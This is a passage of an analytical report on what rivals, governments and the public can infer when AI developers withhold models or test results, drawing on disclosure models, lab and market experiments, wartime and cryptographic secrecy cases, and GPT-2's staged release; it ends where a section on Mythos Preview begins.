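B learns very little from A's silence in this version of the model. B initially puts the chance that A is advanced at 22 per cent, and lowers it to about 20 per cent if A stays silent. Four in five laboratories have no proof of danger to publish, and most of those that do have it decide that the drawbacks of publishing outweigh the benefits, so B has little reason to suspect a laboratory just because it is silent.

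In this model, B can only keep to its planned pace or speed up, so a warning cannot push it below that pace. But Ding notes that if A's lead were too large to overcome, evidence of A's progress would have the opposite effect and discourage B from investing, because B would gain less from moving early against an advanced A. So a warning is most likely to speed up a rival that is close behind and not very worried about accidents, and to discourage one that has no hope of catching up.

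#### Rewards and private channels

In the model, if a government offers laboratories a larger reward for publishing warnings, they publish more of them, but each warning is also more likely to provoke pursuit. Over a wide range of rewards, B's belief about A after a warning stays at u, so an analyst who checked only whether warnings had started to come from more advanced laboratories would miss the faster race.

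If A gets nothing from a warning except a lower risk of an accident, voluntary warnings always reduce that risk overall. A would suffer in the accident too, so it would publish only if the repairs outweighed the danger from a faster rival. Outside rewards remove this guarantee. In the example, a reward of 1.725 units reduces the risk most, by 0.039 percentage points. A reward of 3.25 reduces it by only 0.024 points, and at 6.25, where B speeds up after every warning, the risk rises by 0.077 points. Publicity is one such reward, so if a laboratory warns the public partly to advertise its model, its willingness to speak is no longer evidence that the warning makes people safer.

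A confidential channel helps a great deal, even if it reaches fewer defenders. When Ding adds one to the version with a reward of 3.25, B speeds up after only 8 per cent of public warnings instead of 61 per cent, and the reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold, to 0.159 percentage points. Some advanced laboratories in this version report privately, and even a small chance that B will speed up is enough to make them do so. If B sped up after public warnings more often than that, no advanced laboratory would issue one, and B would have no reason to speed up.

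If a rule made laboratories publish every proof of danger, advanced laboratories could no longer withhold theirs. A warning from A would then leave B 70 per cent sure that A was advanced, and B would always speed up. Compulsory publication would therefore give rivals a more reliable signal of progress than voluntary warnings do.

Ding chose these numbers to illustrate the theorem, so 61 per cent is not a forecast. The direction of the effects is more useful, and several of the effects persist when he varies the distribution of A's reporting costs and allows rivals to differ. The model probably understates what a real rival learns, because it leaves out benchmark results like those that accompanied the warning about Mythos Preview. The rival in the model speeds up only to win a contested market, but a real one might also do so because it has learned that a capability is possible.

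### Reasons to want a signal seen

Ding's laboratory would prefer its rival not to notice its progress, but states often want an adversary to know what they can do, since a secret weapon cannot deter anyone. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes why this is difficult for capabilities that work only while they are secret. The adversary may not believe a state that merely claims to have such a capability, but a demonstration may show the adversary how to defeat it.

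"Conceal or Reveal?" proposes that officials deciding whether to disclose a secret military capability ask whether it is unique and how easily the adversary could counter it. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme in the early 1980s called Canopy Wing for disrupting Soviet military command systems. The Americans had good reason to hide it, because it was valuable and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. In 1983, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications, to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. It had less reason to hide this capability, because other methods could do the same job and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

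In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long (2020) similarly conclude that in long peacetime rivalries, states are more likely to signal a capability that someone could duplicate and that the adversary may struggle to counter. Holmes (2020) reviews that article in *Article Review 145* and stresses that a state can reveal what a weapon does while concealing the technical data behind it. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let the Soviets know that the technology worked and fed them false information about how. In a 1988 assessment, the CIA found no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the technology.

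A state may even want its rival to respond to what it reveals. Mahnken points out in *Selective Disclosure* that revealing part of a capability can provoke competitors to spend money on countermeasures based on an incomplete picture of that capability.

This advice applies only partly to AI. Green and Long worry mainly that an adversary will neutralise a revealed capability. If a model finds flaws in widely used software, the countermeasure is to repair the software, which a responsible developer wants anyway. The danger for AI is that rivals will copy the capability, so a developer may need to keep quiet about the easily duplicated capabilities that a state can reveal with little loss. The stealth example is more encouraging, because it suggests that an adversary can know for years that a technology works without being able to defeat it. It is weaker evidence about copying, which can be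 easier.

Developers can benefit from publicly restricting a model, because customers and investors may take the restriction as proof of technical strength and regulators may take it as proof of caution. Ding quotes OpenAI's chief executive calling Anthropic's presentation of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing". If restrictions attract customers, a developer has some incentive to restrict a model that isn't dangerous, so observers should treat the restriction as weaker evidence of danger.

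How much they should discount it depends on its cost. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a price if it fails to follow through. It distinguishes four kinds:

- **Tying hands:** making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models before release.
- **Sunk costs:** accepting costs from the start, for example by investing in large testing facilities.
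- **Installment costs:** committing to pay later, as with continuing verification or a system for accounting for the chips in data centres.
- **Reducible costs:** paying up front for something that may recover its cost over time, such as research on models that are easier to interpret.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tied the company's hands, because OpenAI would have damaged its reputation if it had ignored its own threshold when testing Astra. The delay that followed resembles an installment cost, since a developer loses more sales the longer it withholds a model.

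An example shows when such a cost makes a signal credible. Suppose that gating a model costs 10 in lost sales and earns the developer a reputation worth 4. A developer with a harmless model would lose 6 by gating it, so it doesn't. If gating a dangerous model also avoids an expected 15 in damages, its developer gains 9, and observers can trust that a gated model is dangerous. But if the reputation becomes worth 12, gating a harmless model yields a profit of 2. Developers will then start gating harmless models, at least until observers notice and the reputation loses its value.

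CSET also warns that senders may signal by accident and that officials without the right context may misread the signals. If a developer restricts a model to reassure its own government, a foreign government may take this as an announcement of a strategic lead.

### Assumptions that fit AI developers poorly

In Grossman's model, everyone agrees that more apples are better, and the seller wants buyers to believe that the box is full. But an AI developer may want investors to think its model is powerful, regulators to think it is safe and rivals to think it is unremarkable. *No news is good news*, which models companies that face lawsuits, shows that investors punish silence if they expect firms to announce good news and reward it if they expect firms to announce bad news. So when a developer says nothing about a model's cyber abilities, an investor may conclude that they are weak, while a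 regulator may conclude that they are dangerous.

Test results are also harder to verify than a count of apples. Grossman limited his result to claims that a third party could easily check, such as the weight of a diamond, and excluded ones like "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". "This model cannot help build a weapon" is closer to the doctor's claim. A tester can prove that a model has a capability by demonstrating it, but a failed attempt may mean only that the tester used the wrong method. Proving that a model is dangerous is therefore easier than proving that it is safe, and a developer with a harmless model may be unable to clear itself of suspicion, which unravelling requires it to do.

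The worked examples assume that observers know the underlying frequencies. Golding argued that buyers would correct mistaken ideas about how often tests fail by watching how many products went on sale with no stated quality. That is reasonable for used cars, but developers release only a few frontier models a year, the models' abilities change quickly, and outsiders may never find out which withheld models were dangerous. Two well-informed observers could start with estimates of 5 per cent and 50 per cent instead of agreeing on 20, and a noisy signal would leave their estimates far apart.

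Grossman also assumed a seller who would never deal with the same buyers again, to give the seller the strongest possible motive to mislead them. But AI developers face the same rivals, regulators and customers with every release. A developer could in principle earn a reputation for publishing all its results, good or bad, and outsiders would then have less reason to suspect it when it had nothing to publish. Golding doubted that such reputations would last, because a firm that has earned one can profit from it by hiding a bad result. He also cautioned that real consumers are not always as rational as those in his model. An observer who doesn't ask why a developer is silent will infer less than any of these models predict.

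## Experiments and market studies on how people read silence

The unravelling argument holds only if observers assume the worst about anything a sender leaves out. Economists have tested whether people do this, mostly with students playing for money. They usually find that people are suspicious of silence, but less suspicious than the argument assumes.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) is one of the most direct tests. In a simple game, a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then had to act. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were correct. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, at least when they got no repeated feedback on their decisions.

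Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, tried to make receivers more sceptical by letting some of them consult each other and by giving the game a realistic context. Neither changed their guesses much. Senders also made mistakes. Given how receivers guessed, senders with middling values would have earned more by disclosing them more often.

### An experiment with full feedback

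The receivers in those experiments might simply have needed practice. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) had 414 students at two New York universities play 30 rounds each, with a new partner chosen at random every time. After each round, both players saw what the sender had known, what the sender had shown and how good the receiver's guess was.

Each round uses an urn that is equally likely to be red or yellow. In the red urn, 45 per cent of the balls carry the letter A, 25 per cent B, 20 per cent C and 10 per cent D. The yellow urn has the same percentages in reverse order, so an A suggests red and a D suggests yellow. The sender sees the urn's colour and some balls drawn from it, and may show balls to the receiver but cannot fake them. The receiver then states the probability that the urn is red. Receivers earn more for accurate guesses, while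 senders earn more the higher the receiver's guess.

In the simplest version, the sender draws one ball and either shows it or shows nothing. In theory, anyone with an A, B or C should show it, so a receiver who sees nothing should assume a D and put the chance of red at 10/(10 + 45), or 18 per cent. In practice, senders drew something better than a D 78 per cent of the time but showed the ball only 66 per cent of the time. They therefore hid at least 15 per cent of the balls they should have shown.

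When senders depart from theory like this, an empty message no longer means exactly what the theory predicts. Farina and colleagues therefore compared each guess with the best guess a receiver could make knowing how senders actually behaved. The table shows the average error in percentage points over the last 15 rounds.

| What the receiver saw | Sender could show one ball | Sender could show up to three |
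|---|---|---|
| Every ball the sender had drawn | 5.0 too high | 3.3 too low (not significant) |
| Nothing | 9.9 too high | 14.6 too high |
| A full message chosen from 10 balls | 11.6 too high | 4.7 too high (not significant) |
| A full message chosen from 50 balls | 10.1 too high | 11.3 too high |

Receivers in the one-ball version were about 5 points too optimistic even when the sender had hidden nothing, so silence accounts for only about half of their 9.9-point error. The three-ball version gives a cleaner contrast, but senders there sent only 39 empty messages in the rounds analysed. In many versions receivers grew more sceptical as the session went on, but 15 rounds of complete feedback did not eliminate their error.

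The versions with 10 or 50 balls are more like a company's press release, because the sender has far more evidence than it can show. With 50 balls, even a sender with the yellow urn has a 99.5 per cent chance of holding at least one A, so a single A is almost no evidence of which urn the sender has. Receivers partly understood this. On seeing an A, they put the chance of red at 82 per cent on average if the sender had drawn only one ball, and at 64 per cent if the sender had drawn 50. In three of the four versions where senders could choose what to show, receivers' scepticism increased by about two-thirds as much as it should have, and in the fourth by 80 per cent as much. People who read five benchmarks chosen by a developer will probably also discount them, but not by enough.

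Receivers also misjudge silence when a sender discloses one thing and withholds another. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders had two attributes to report. They expected receivers to be more suspicious of a missing attribute if the other had been disclosed, but receivers were not. A developer that publishes its biology results and leaves out its cyber results may therefore attract less suspicion than it expects.

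### Films that critics could not see

Students playing for about $30 may not behave like people making real purchases. Film releases provide a test outside the laboratory. Studios usually show a film to critics before release but occasionally refuse to, which is called a cold opening. If audiences took the lack of reviews as a sign of a bad film, a studio would gain nothing by withholding it from critics. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, studied 1,303 films with wide American releases and found that cold opening was associated with 10 to 30 per cent more domestic box-office revenue.

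*Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (2013), by the same economists, reports that roughly one film in ten opened cold, without advance reviews, between 2000 and 2009. Critics later gave these films an average of 30 out of 100, and none reached 67, so the missing reviews were a reliable warning. Fans rated them about half a point out of ten lower than reviewed films of similar quality, which suggests that they had expected something better. The gain from opening cold was smaller in foreign markets such as Mexico, where films tended to open after the American reviews had come out. An early version of *To Review or Not to Review?*, which covered 856 films, found a gain of 15 per cent in the United States but none abroad or in DVD sales.

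Studios choose which films to hide, so the revenue gap might have another cause. To try to account for this, Brown and colleagues compared cold-opened films with reviewed ones that had been about equally likely to open cold, and the estimated gain rose to between 35 and 55 per cent. They also considered whether studios were hiding bad films with excellent trailers. If so, the cold-opened films with the most marketing should have gained the most from opening cold, but they gained less. A harder problem is that the gain comes almost entirely from 2006 to 2009. For 2000 to 2005, when only 43 of the films in the main analysis opened cold, it was not statistically significant. The evidence that audiences infer too little from missing reviews is decent, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

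Studios seem to have learned from experience faster than their audiences. They opened 6 per cent of films cold in the first period and 18 per cent in the second. Brown and colleagues suggest that studios initially overestimated how suspicious filmgoers would be, then noticed that unreviewed films often did fine. AI developers could likewise learn that unpublished test results arouse less suspicion than they expected.

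Brown and colleagues acknowledge that many filmgoers probably didn't know whether critics had seen a film. People who didn't notice the silence couldn't draw any conclusion from it. Most of the public likewise wouldn't notice if a developer quietly kept a model in-house. An announced restriction makes news, so the findings on silence apply only to what the announcement leaves out, such as the test score or the reason for the restriction.

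The film study and the experiments suggest that casual observers learn less from silence than the formal models predict, so a developer that says nothing hides more than those models imply. The effect has limits, though. Receivers in the laboratory did lower their guesses when senders had more to hide, and a studio that released a bad film without screening it for critics first still had to sell a bad film.

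### Investors who are paid to notice

*No News is News* (Giglio and Shue, 2013) examines over 5,000 company mergers announced between 1970 and 2010. After an announcement, investors may wait months to find out whether the deal will go through. The chance that a pending deal will complete in a given week starts near zero, peaks around week 25 and falls back towards zero after a year, so investors can learn something just from how long the deal has been pending.

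If share prices fully reflected this, an investor in these deals would earn about the same average return every week. But for cash deals, the average return was about 0.2 per cent a week in the first few weeks and over 0.4 per cent around week 25. Investors underestimated the chance of completion when it was high and overestimated it when it was low. Giglio and Shue calculate that the beliefs implied by prices varied about 25 per cent less than the true chances did. They concluded that changes in risk could not explain the pattern.

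So market prices reflected most, but not all, of the information in "no news". The errors were largest for small and thinly traded deals, where high trading costs make it harder for sophisticated investors to profit from other people's mistakes. The 25 per cent figure covers the whole market, including amateurs, so the best professionals presumably did better.

The merger study tests how investors read delay rather than deliberate concealment, since merging companies are not necessarily hiding anything while investors wait. A late earnings report is a closer parallel to a model that fails to appear. Giglio and Shue cite a 2002 study by Bagnoli, Kross and Watts, which found that share prices fall when a company reports its earnings late. Investors can spot such delays because companies report on a fairly regular schedule. AI developers don't have to release models on a schedule, so it is harder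 to tell whether a model is late.

### Would an intelligence service do better?

None of these studies tested intelligence analysts, and none of the experiments used an AI developer's decision to release or withhold a model. Any argument that an intelligence service would read silence better than the people in the studies has to be based on how its situation differs from theirs.

An analyst assigned to follow OpenAI would notice more than a filmgoer, because the analyst would know which models were due, which tests the company normally published and which ones were missing this time. But the analyst could still misread the omission, as laboratory receivers misread empty messages they could hardly overlook. Analysts might not correct one another's mistakes either, since consulting did so little for Montero and Sheth's receivers.

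Patience helps only if the analyst eventually finds out the truth. The students in New York found out after every round, while a government watching frontier AI gets much less feedback. Some cases resolve quickly, as Astra's did, but the government would need years to see as many resolved cases as the students saw in a 75-minute session.

On the other hand, the students faced a different partner each round, while an intelligence service watches the same few developers for years and can learn their habits. This could be an advantage, because senders in the experiment differed a lot. Some senders (9 per cent in one version and 17 per cent in another) refused to mislead receivers even though it cost them money. If the urn was yellow, they avoided showing their best balls and often showed their worst. A missing result from a developer with that kind of record would mean something different from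 one at a company that always advertises its best scores.

An intelligence service also has a harder task than the students, who knew how many balls the sender had drawn and how many it could show. An outsider usually doesn't know how many tests a developer ran, or whether it ran a particular test at all. In the experiment, more suspicion of an empty message would have improved the average guess. But companies often hold back real models for ordinary reasons, so a suspicious analyst can easily infer a dangerous capability that doesn't exist. Training may reduce the students' error but introduce the opposite one, particularly in an agency that would be blamed more for missing a threat than for raising a false alarm.

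The biggest difference from these studies is that an intelligence service has other sources. If it has stolen a model's test results, it does not need to interpret the developer's silence. The film study suggests that other sources matter, because keeping critics from seeing films before release gained studios less in countries where audiences could already read the American reviews.

Weaker sources are less of a safeguard. In Chen and Jin's experiment (*When Public Signals Backfire*, 2026), receivers also saw a public signal related to what the sender knew. When the signal was favourable, senders disclosed less and receivers guessed higher after silence. The signal could leave receivers less informed than they would have been without it. The loss was greatest when the signal was moderately reliable, good enough to change people's beliefs but too poor to replace what senders stopped disclosing.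 Rumours and leaked benchmark scores could have this effect on people who follow AI. Secret intelligence is less likely to, because a developer that doesn't know what a foreign service has learned cannot adjust its disclosures to match.

An intelligence service probably learns much more from silence than the students or filmgoers did, mostly because it has other sources and has followed the same companies for a long time. Many of the people who need to defend themselves have neither advantage. A hospital running old software, for example, is unlikely to have anyone tracking which AI models are late or which test results are missing. If a developer keeps quiet about a model that can break into such software, the hospital is more likely than a foreign intelligence service to be caught unaware.

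## Historical cases in which secrecy gave a discovery away

People in experiments usually infer too little from silence, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, and correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project. His case and five others give some idea of what outsiders can infer from a restriction and how long it takes them. The outsiders usually learned that something existed well before they learned how it worked, and some drew the wrong conclusion.

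### The missing fission papers

American physicists had themselves restricted publication on fission. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) traces the idea to Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who proposed in 1935 that physicists share dangerous nuclear results only with laboratories in a few friendly countries. In the spring of 1939, colleagues at Columbia University agreed to delay their fission papers, but a French team led by Frédéric Joliot would not wait, and the plan collapsed. In June 1940, with France falling to Germany, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin revived the plan by asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within a few weeks, his committee was vetting all American work on fission and holding back whatever it thought sensitive.

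Anyone who followed American science during the war could see that publication was being restricted. TIME reported at the time that two national scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" of research publications, and that *Physical Review* was coming out once a month instead of twice.

Flyorov had a personal reason to check the journals. In 1940 he and a colleague, Konstantin Petrzhak, had discovered that uranium sometimes splits on its own, and he might have expected foreign physicists to respond. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published anything on fission for two years. He first wrote to Igor Kurchatov, who later ran the Soviet bomb project, but got no reply, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. In April 1942, about 22 months after Breit's committee began work, he wrote to Stalin.

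He was right that the Americans and the British were building a bomb, but he argued that the Germans must be building one too. In *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian says that Germany had a research project but essentially decided not to go ahead with a weapon. German scientists, like their British and French colleagues, had stopped publishing anything remotely useful to the military when war broke out in 1939. They would have done so with or without a bomb programme, so their silence was weak evidence of one. The American silence was more informative because it began while the United States was still neutral and other research was appearing more or less freely.

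It is also unclear how much Flyorov's letter mattered. It might not have made a difference on its own, according to a New York Review of Books review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*. A British report concluding that a bomb was feasible had reached Moscow through a spy in October 1941, six months before the letter. Nobody acted on it, partly because the German army was approaching Moscow and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick. Stalin did not order a study of whether a uranium bomb was possible until 28 September 1942, after more intelligence had arrived, including reports of German work.

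Even then the project stayed small. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov were asking for another 400 people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Stalin made it a crash programme only after the bombing of Hiroshima, and by 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people, most of them miners, prospectors and construction workers. The bombing proved that the weapon worked, and this had a far greater effect on the Soviet project than the missing papers or even the stolen report.

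Publication had also given away more than the later silence did. In April 1939 Joliot's team published an estimate that convinced many physicists that a nuclear chain reaction was a real possibility. The physicist George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and two groups of German scientists wrote to their authorities. Weart concludes that the paper prompted officially supported research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. Secrecy led to a single letter to Stalin after 22 months, which looks like a small drawback by comparison.

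### A short story, a lawsuit and a warning

In 1944 the American army nearly created another conspicuous gap. The March issue of the magazine *Astounding* carried "Deadline", a story by Cleve Cartmill about an atomic bomb, and security officers suspected a leak from the real project. The editor, John W. Campbell, persuaded them that Cartmill had used only material from public libraries, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Cartmill, Cleve*. Campbell also convinced the army that suppressing such stories would be, in the words of the fan magazine *Scientifictionist* (1946), a "deadly tip-off to the enemy".

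Campbell's argument depended on what readers expected. *Astounding* had been printing atomic stories since at least 1941, so regular readers might have noticed if the stories had stopped, whereas a magazine that had never run one could have rejected "Deadline" without anyone noticing. The army let Campbell carry on, so nobody found out whether he was right. He also had an obvious interest in keeping his magazine free of censors.

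In 1979 the US government confirmed part of a secret by trying to stop an article about it. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the article together from public sources and interviews, an example of mosaic inference. Ordinarily, readers would have had little reason to believe him. But in March the government asked a court to block the article, and officials swore that it contained Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets. Everyone following the case then knew that Morland had got something important right.

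The court issued an injunction, but the government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. Quieter approaches would have had problems too. The Department of Energy had offered to help rewrite the article without the secret passages, but its edits would have shown the magazine which passages mattered. If officials had ignored the article, readers would have had to judge Morland's accuracy themselves, which a foreign weapons laboratory might have been able to do. Five countries had already tested hydrogen bombs by 1979, so confirming the article's accuracy could only have helped countries that hadn't.

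Public warnings can also draw attention to an idea. In late 2001 the journalist Alan Cullison obtained an al-Qaeda computer in Kabul. It held a memo from April 1999 in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the group's leader, wrote that the group had become aware of the potential of biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about them. This is an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, but it came from Western officials publicly naming a whole class of weapon, without any secrecy or restriction.

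The memo is striking but weak evidence. Zawahiri was arguing for a weapons programme, so he had a reason to emphasise the enemy's fear. The group could have come across the idea in many other places, and there is no public evidence that it ever produced a usable biological weapon.

### Two algorithms with missing explanations

Cryptography offers a more precise test, because outsiders can study a published algorithm indefinitely and the dates are clear. A team at IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher for protecting commercial data, around 1974. The US government adopted it in 1977 and published the entire algorithm, but not the reasons for its design. Coppersmith, who had helped design the cipher, gave those reasons in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He admitted to having strong opinions about its history.

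The IBM team had discovered a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker takes two messages that differ in a known way, has both encrypted with the same secret key, and compares the results. At each stage the cipher mixes the same piece of the key into both messages, so the key cancels out of the difference between them. The attacker can therefore predict how that difference will probably change from stage to stage. If the encrypted messages differ as predicted, the attacker can work backwards to deduce parts of the key.

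DES resists the attack mainly because of eight lookup tables called S-boxes. Each table has 32 pairs of inputs with any given difference, and the designers required that no more than eight of those pairs produce the same output difference. A cryptographer who read that rule would have wondered why differences mattered, and might soon have worked out the attack. After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), the designers kept their reasons secret, because the attack worked against many other ciphers and the United States did not want to lose its advantage.

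Outsiders could see that the designers of DES had chosen its tables carefully and would not say why. Many suspected a "trap door", a hidden weakness that would let the government read messages, but the designers were hiding a strength. Their secrecy kept the attack from becoming known, but it damaged trust in a cipher that was better than it looked. Cryptographers speculated in much the same way in 2015, when the NSA changed its guidance on elliptic-curve encryption without fully explaining why.

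Researchers eventually found the attack on their own. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began investigating it in 1988. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES at a 1989 conference without revealing the technique. In 1990 Sean Murphy published the method, which he had used against a different cipher. It is unclear whether the demonstration prompted him.

Biham and Shamir later estimated that breaking the full DES would take about 160 trillion chosen messages, all encrypted by the target's own machine. According to the encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard*, the S-boxes resisted the attack much better than random tables would have, which strongly suggested that IBM had known about the attack in the 1970s. The S-boxes had been in print since DES was published, and outsiders had even reconstructed several of their design rules, but they recognised what the rules were for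 only once they had the attack.

The second algorithm was a hash function, which reduces a file of any length to a short "digest" that serves as its fingerprint. It is secure only if nobody can find a collision, meaning two different files with the same digest. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted the NSA's Secure Hash Algorithm, now called SHA-0, in May 1993. On 22 April 1994 NIST announced that the NSA had found a "minor flaw", which it did not describe. NIST approved the replacement, SHA-1, a year later, and its *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 180–1* (1995) said only that the revision improved security.

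NIST could keep the flaw secret, but it had to publish the correction because everyone who used the standard needed it. Anyone could then compare the two versions and see that the NSA had added a single operation, which shifts some bits by one place. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier noted in *Thoughts on the NSA's correction to SHA* (1994) that this took one extra line of low-level code.

Schneier posted his comments in June 1994, two months after the announcement. He drew conclusions about the NSA from the correction, but they did not show him how to attack SHA-0. He thought, plausibly, that the agency had adapted an academic design to avoid exposing its own methods, and had therefore skipped its usual years of review. He also predicted that the NSA would never release Skipjack, a secret cipher it had designed for encrypted telephones, because a generation of academics had learned to analyse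 ciphers from the published DES. The agency released Skipjack in 1998.

Chabaud and Joux published an attack in *Differential Collisions in SHA-0* (1998), more than four years after the announcement. SHA-0 stretches each block of a message from 16 words of 32 bits to 80 words before scrambling it. Without the extra shift, the stretching step treats each of the 32 bit positions separately. Chabaud and Joux could therefore check all 65,536 patterns for a single position, and they found 128 that met their basic conditions. The attack they designed from these patterns would take about 2⁶¹ steps. The standard method of searching for a collision needs 2⁸⁰, roughly half a million times as many.

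The attack gave no advantage against SHA-1, so the correction did fix the weakness it exploited. The Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang had independently discovered the same weakness in 1997. But the NSA may have been worried about a different attack. *Collisions of SHA-0 and Reduced SHA-1* (2005) says that the published attack only partially explains why the agency withdrew SHA-0.

### How long it took

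| Case | Restriction or warning | What outsiders inferred or found | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers | Physicists withhold papers from June 1940 | Flyorov infers a secret project, April 1942 | About 22 months |
| Atomic fiction | Army considers suppressing stories in 1944, but does not | Nothing | None to measure |
| DES | Designers' reasons withheld when the cipher becomes a standard, 1977 | Researchers publish the attack, 1990 | About 13 years |
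| SHA-0 | NIST announces an unexplained flaw, April 1994 | Researchers find an attack in 1997 and publish one in 1998 | 3 to 4 years |
| *The Progressive* | Government sues, March 1979 | Readers learn that the article contains real secrets | Almost none |
| Al-Qaeda memo | Officials warn publicly during the 1990s | Group takes an interest in biological weapons by April 1999 | Unknown |

The delays reflect different tasks, so an average would be meaningless. Readers of *The Progressive* only had to notice that the government was confirming a claim already in front of them. Flyorov had to notice that something was missing, but he already knew enough physics to guess why. Cryptographers had to do original research, which took years even though they knew from the correction to SHA-0 where to look.

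The longer delays are probably a poor guide to the present. Few academics worked on ciphers in the 1970s, and they did the mathematics without AI. An unexplained correction published today would attract many more people, with much better tools.

### Secrets that stayed secret

These cases cannot show how often secrecy gives a discovery away. We know about them because outsiders noticed a restriction and left a record, such as the letter to Stalin, and we can't tell from them how many restrictions went unnoticed. The record also leaves out some cases in which secrecy did give a discovery away, because an intelligence service that learns something from a rival's silence has good reason to keep quiet about it. For example, historians could interview many of the people involved in the Soviet bomb project only from the late 1980s.

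Looking at everything a single restriction covered can reduce the bias. In the spring of 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how carbon behaves when exposed to neutrons and found it suitable for a nuclear reactor. Fermi thought it absurd to keep the result secret, but a senior colleague persuaded him to. Later that year German scientists did their own experiments, wrongly concluded that carbon was unsuitable, and turned to a much rarer material that they never had enough of. Soviet scientists didn't seriously consider carbon at first. Weart thinks publishing the American measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

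The physicists' censorship revealed to Flyorov that a project existed, but it also protected at least one of the project's most valuable results. A history that included only his letter would make the policy look like a failure.

Cases of people who saw a restriction and demonstrably learned nothing from it would also be useful, but clear examples are scarce. The obvious candidates are German physicists, who could have noticed the same gap in American journals. Yet when a group of them in Allied captivity heard about Hiroshima on the radio, Werner Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the bomb was atomic. They had either missed the gap or made little of it.

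The first American hydrogen bomb test, in November 1952, is a closer case, although outsiders saw a test rather than a restriction. The Soviet Union knew about the test but not the design. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), reports evidence that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from the test, and they continued with an unworkable approach until early 1954. But the test made their work more urgent.

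Lucky guesses are also more likely to be remembered than wrong ones. In January 1939 a secretary at Columbia opened a telegram from Paris by mistake, and Szilard learned that it said Joliot's experiments were secret. He assumed they were about fission and wrote to Joliot on 2 February, suggesting that physicists might need to stop publishing. Joliot's team was working on fission by then, but it had begun only in late January, and Weart could not establish what the telegram was about. If the team had been working on something else, Szilard's guess would probably be forgotten.

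## GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview, announced and then withheld

Flyorov and the cryptographers had to infer what someone was hiding. Outsiders didn't have to do this with GPT-2, because OpenAI announced the language model in 2019 and explained why it would not release it. Anthropic did the same with Mythos Preview in 2026. Both companies published so much that rivals probably learned more from the announcements than from the restrictions.

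### GPT-2

GPT-2 continued any text a user gave it, and some of its samples read like human writing. OpenAI announced it in *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019). The company feared people would use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. It released a small version and a technical paper, but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right. It expected some researchers to copy the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the risks.

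OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. The February version had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November.

By then others had built models of the same size. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained one on at least as much hardware as OpenAI had used, but it was far worse than GPT-2. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where lower scores are better, it scored 109 to GPT-2's 8.6. Leahy explained in *Addendum* that he hadn't known all the details of OpenAI's method. He decided not to release his model.

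On 22 August two master's students at Brown University, who had never worked on language models before, published a copy of GPT-2 that performed about as well as the original on most datasets. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain that they adapted the code of Grover, a similar model, and rebuilt the dataset from OpenAI's description. The computing power would have cost about $50,000 to rent. Two days earlier OpenAI had noted that nobody had publicly released a model of that size, although it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

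These groups learned almost nothing from the restriction about how to build the model. They could work from OpenAI's paper, which gave the model's design, size and data source (web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted). But the restriction did give some of them a reason to try. Gokaslan and colleagues built their copy to show that the model was too easy to replicate for withholding it to work.

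The restriction on GPT-2 was misleading evidence of danger. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Readers in one study had given the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 they gave text from the version that was already public. The staged release may have prevented some misuse, but anyone could have downloaded the Brown model during its last two and a half months. Outsiders who concluded in February that OpenAI had a uniquely dangerous model overestimated both the danger and OpenAI's lead.

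### The leak and the announcement of Mythos

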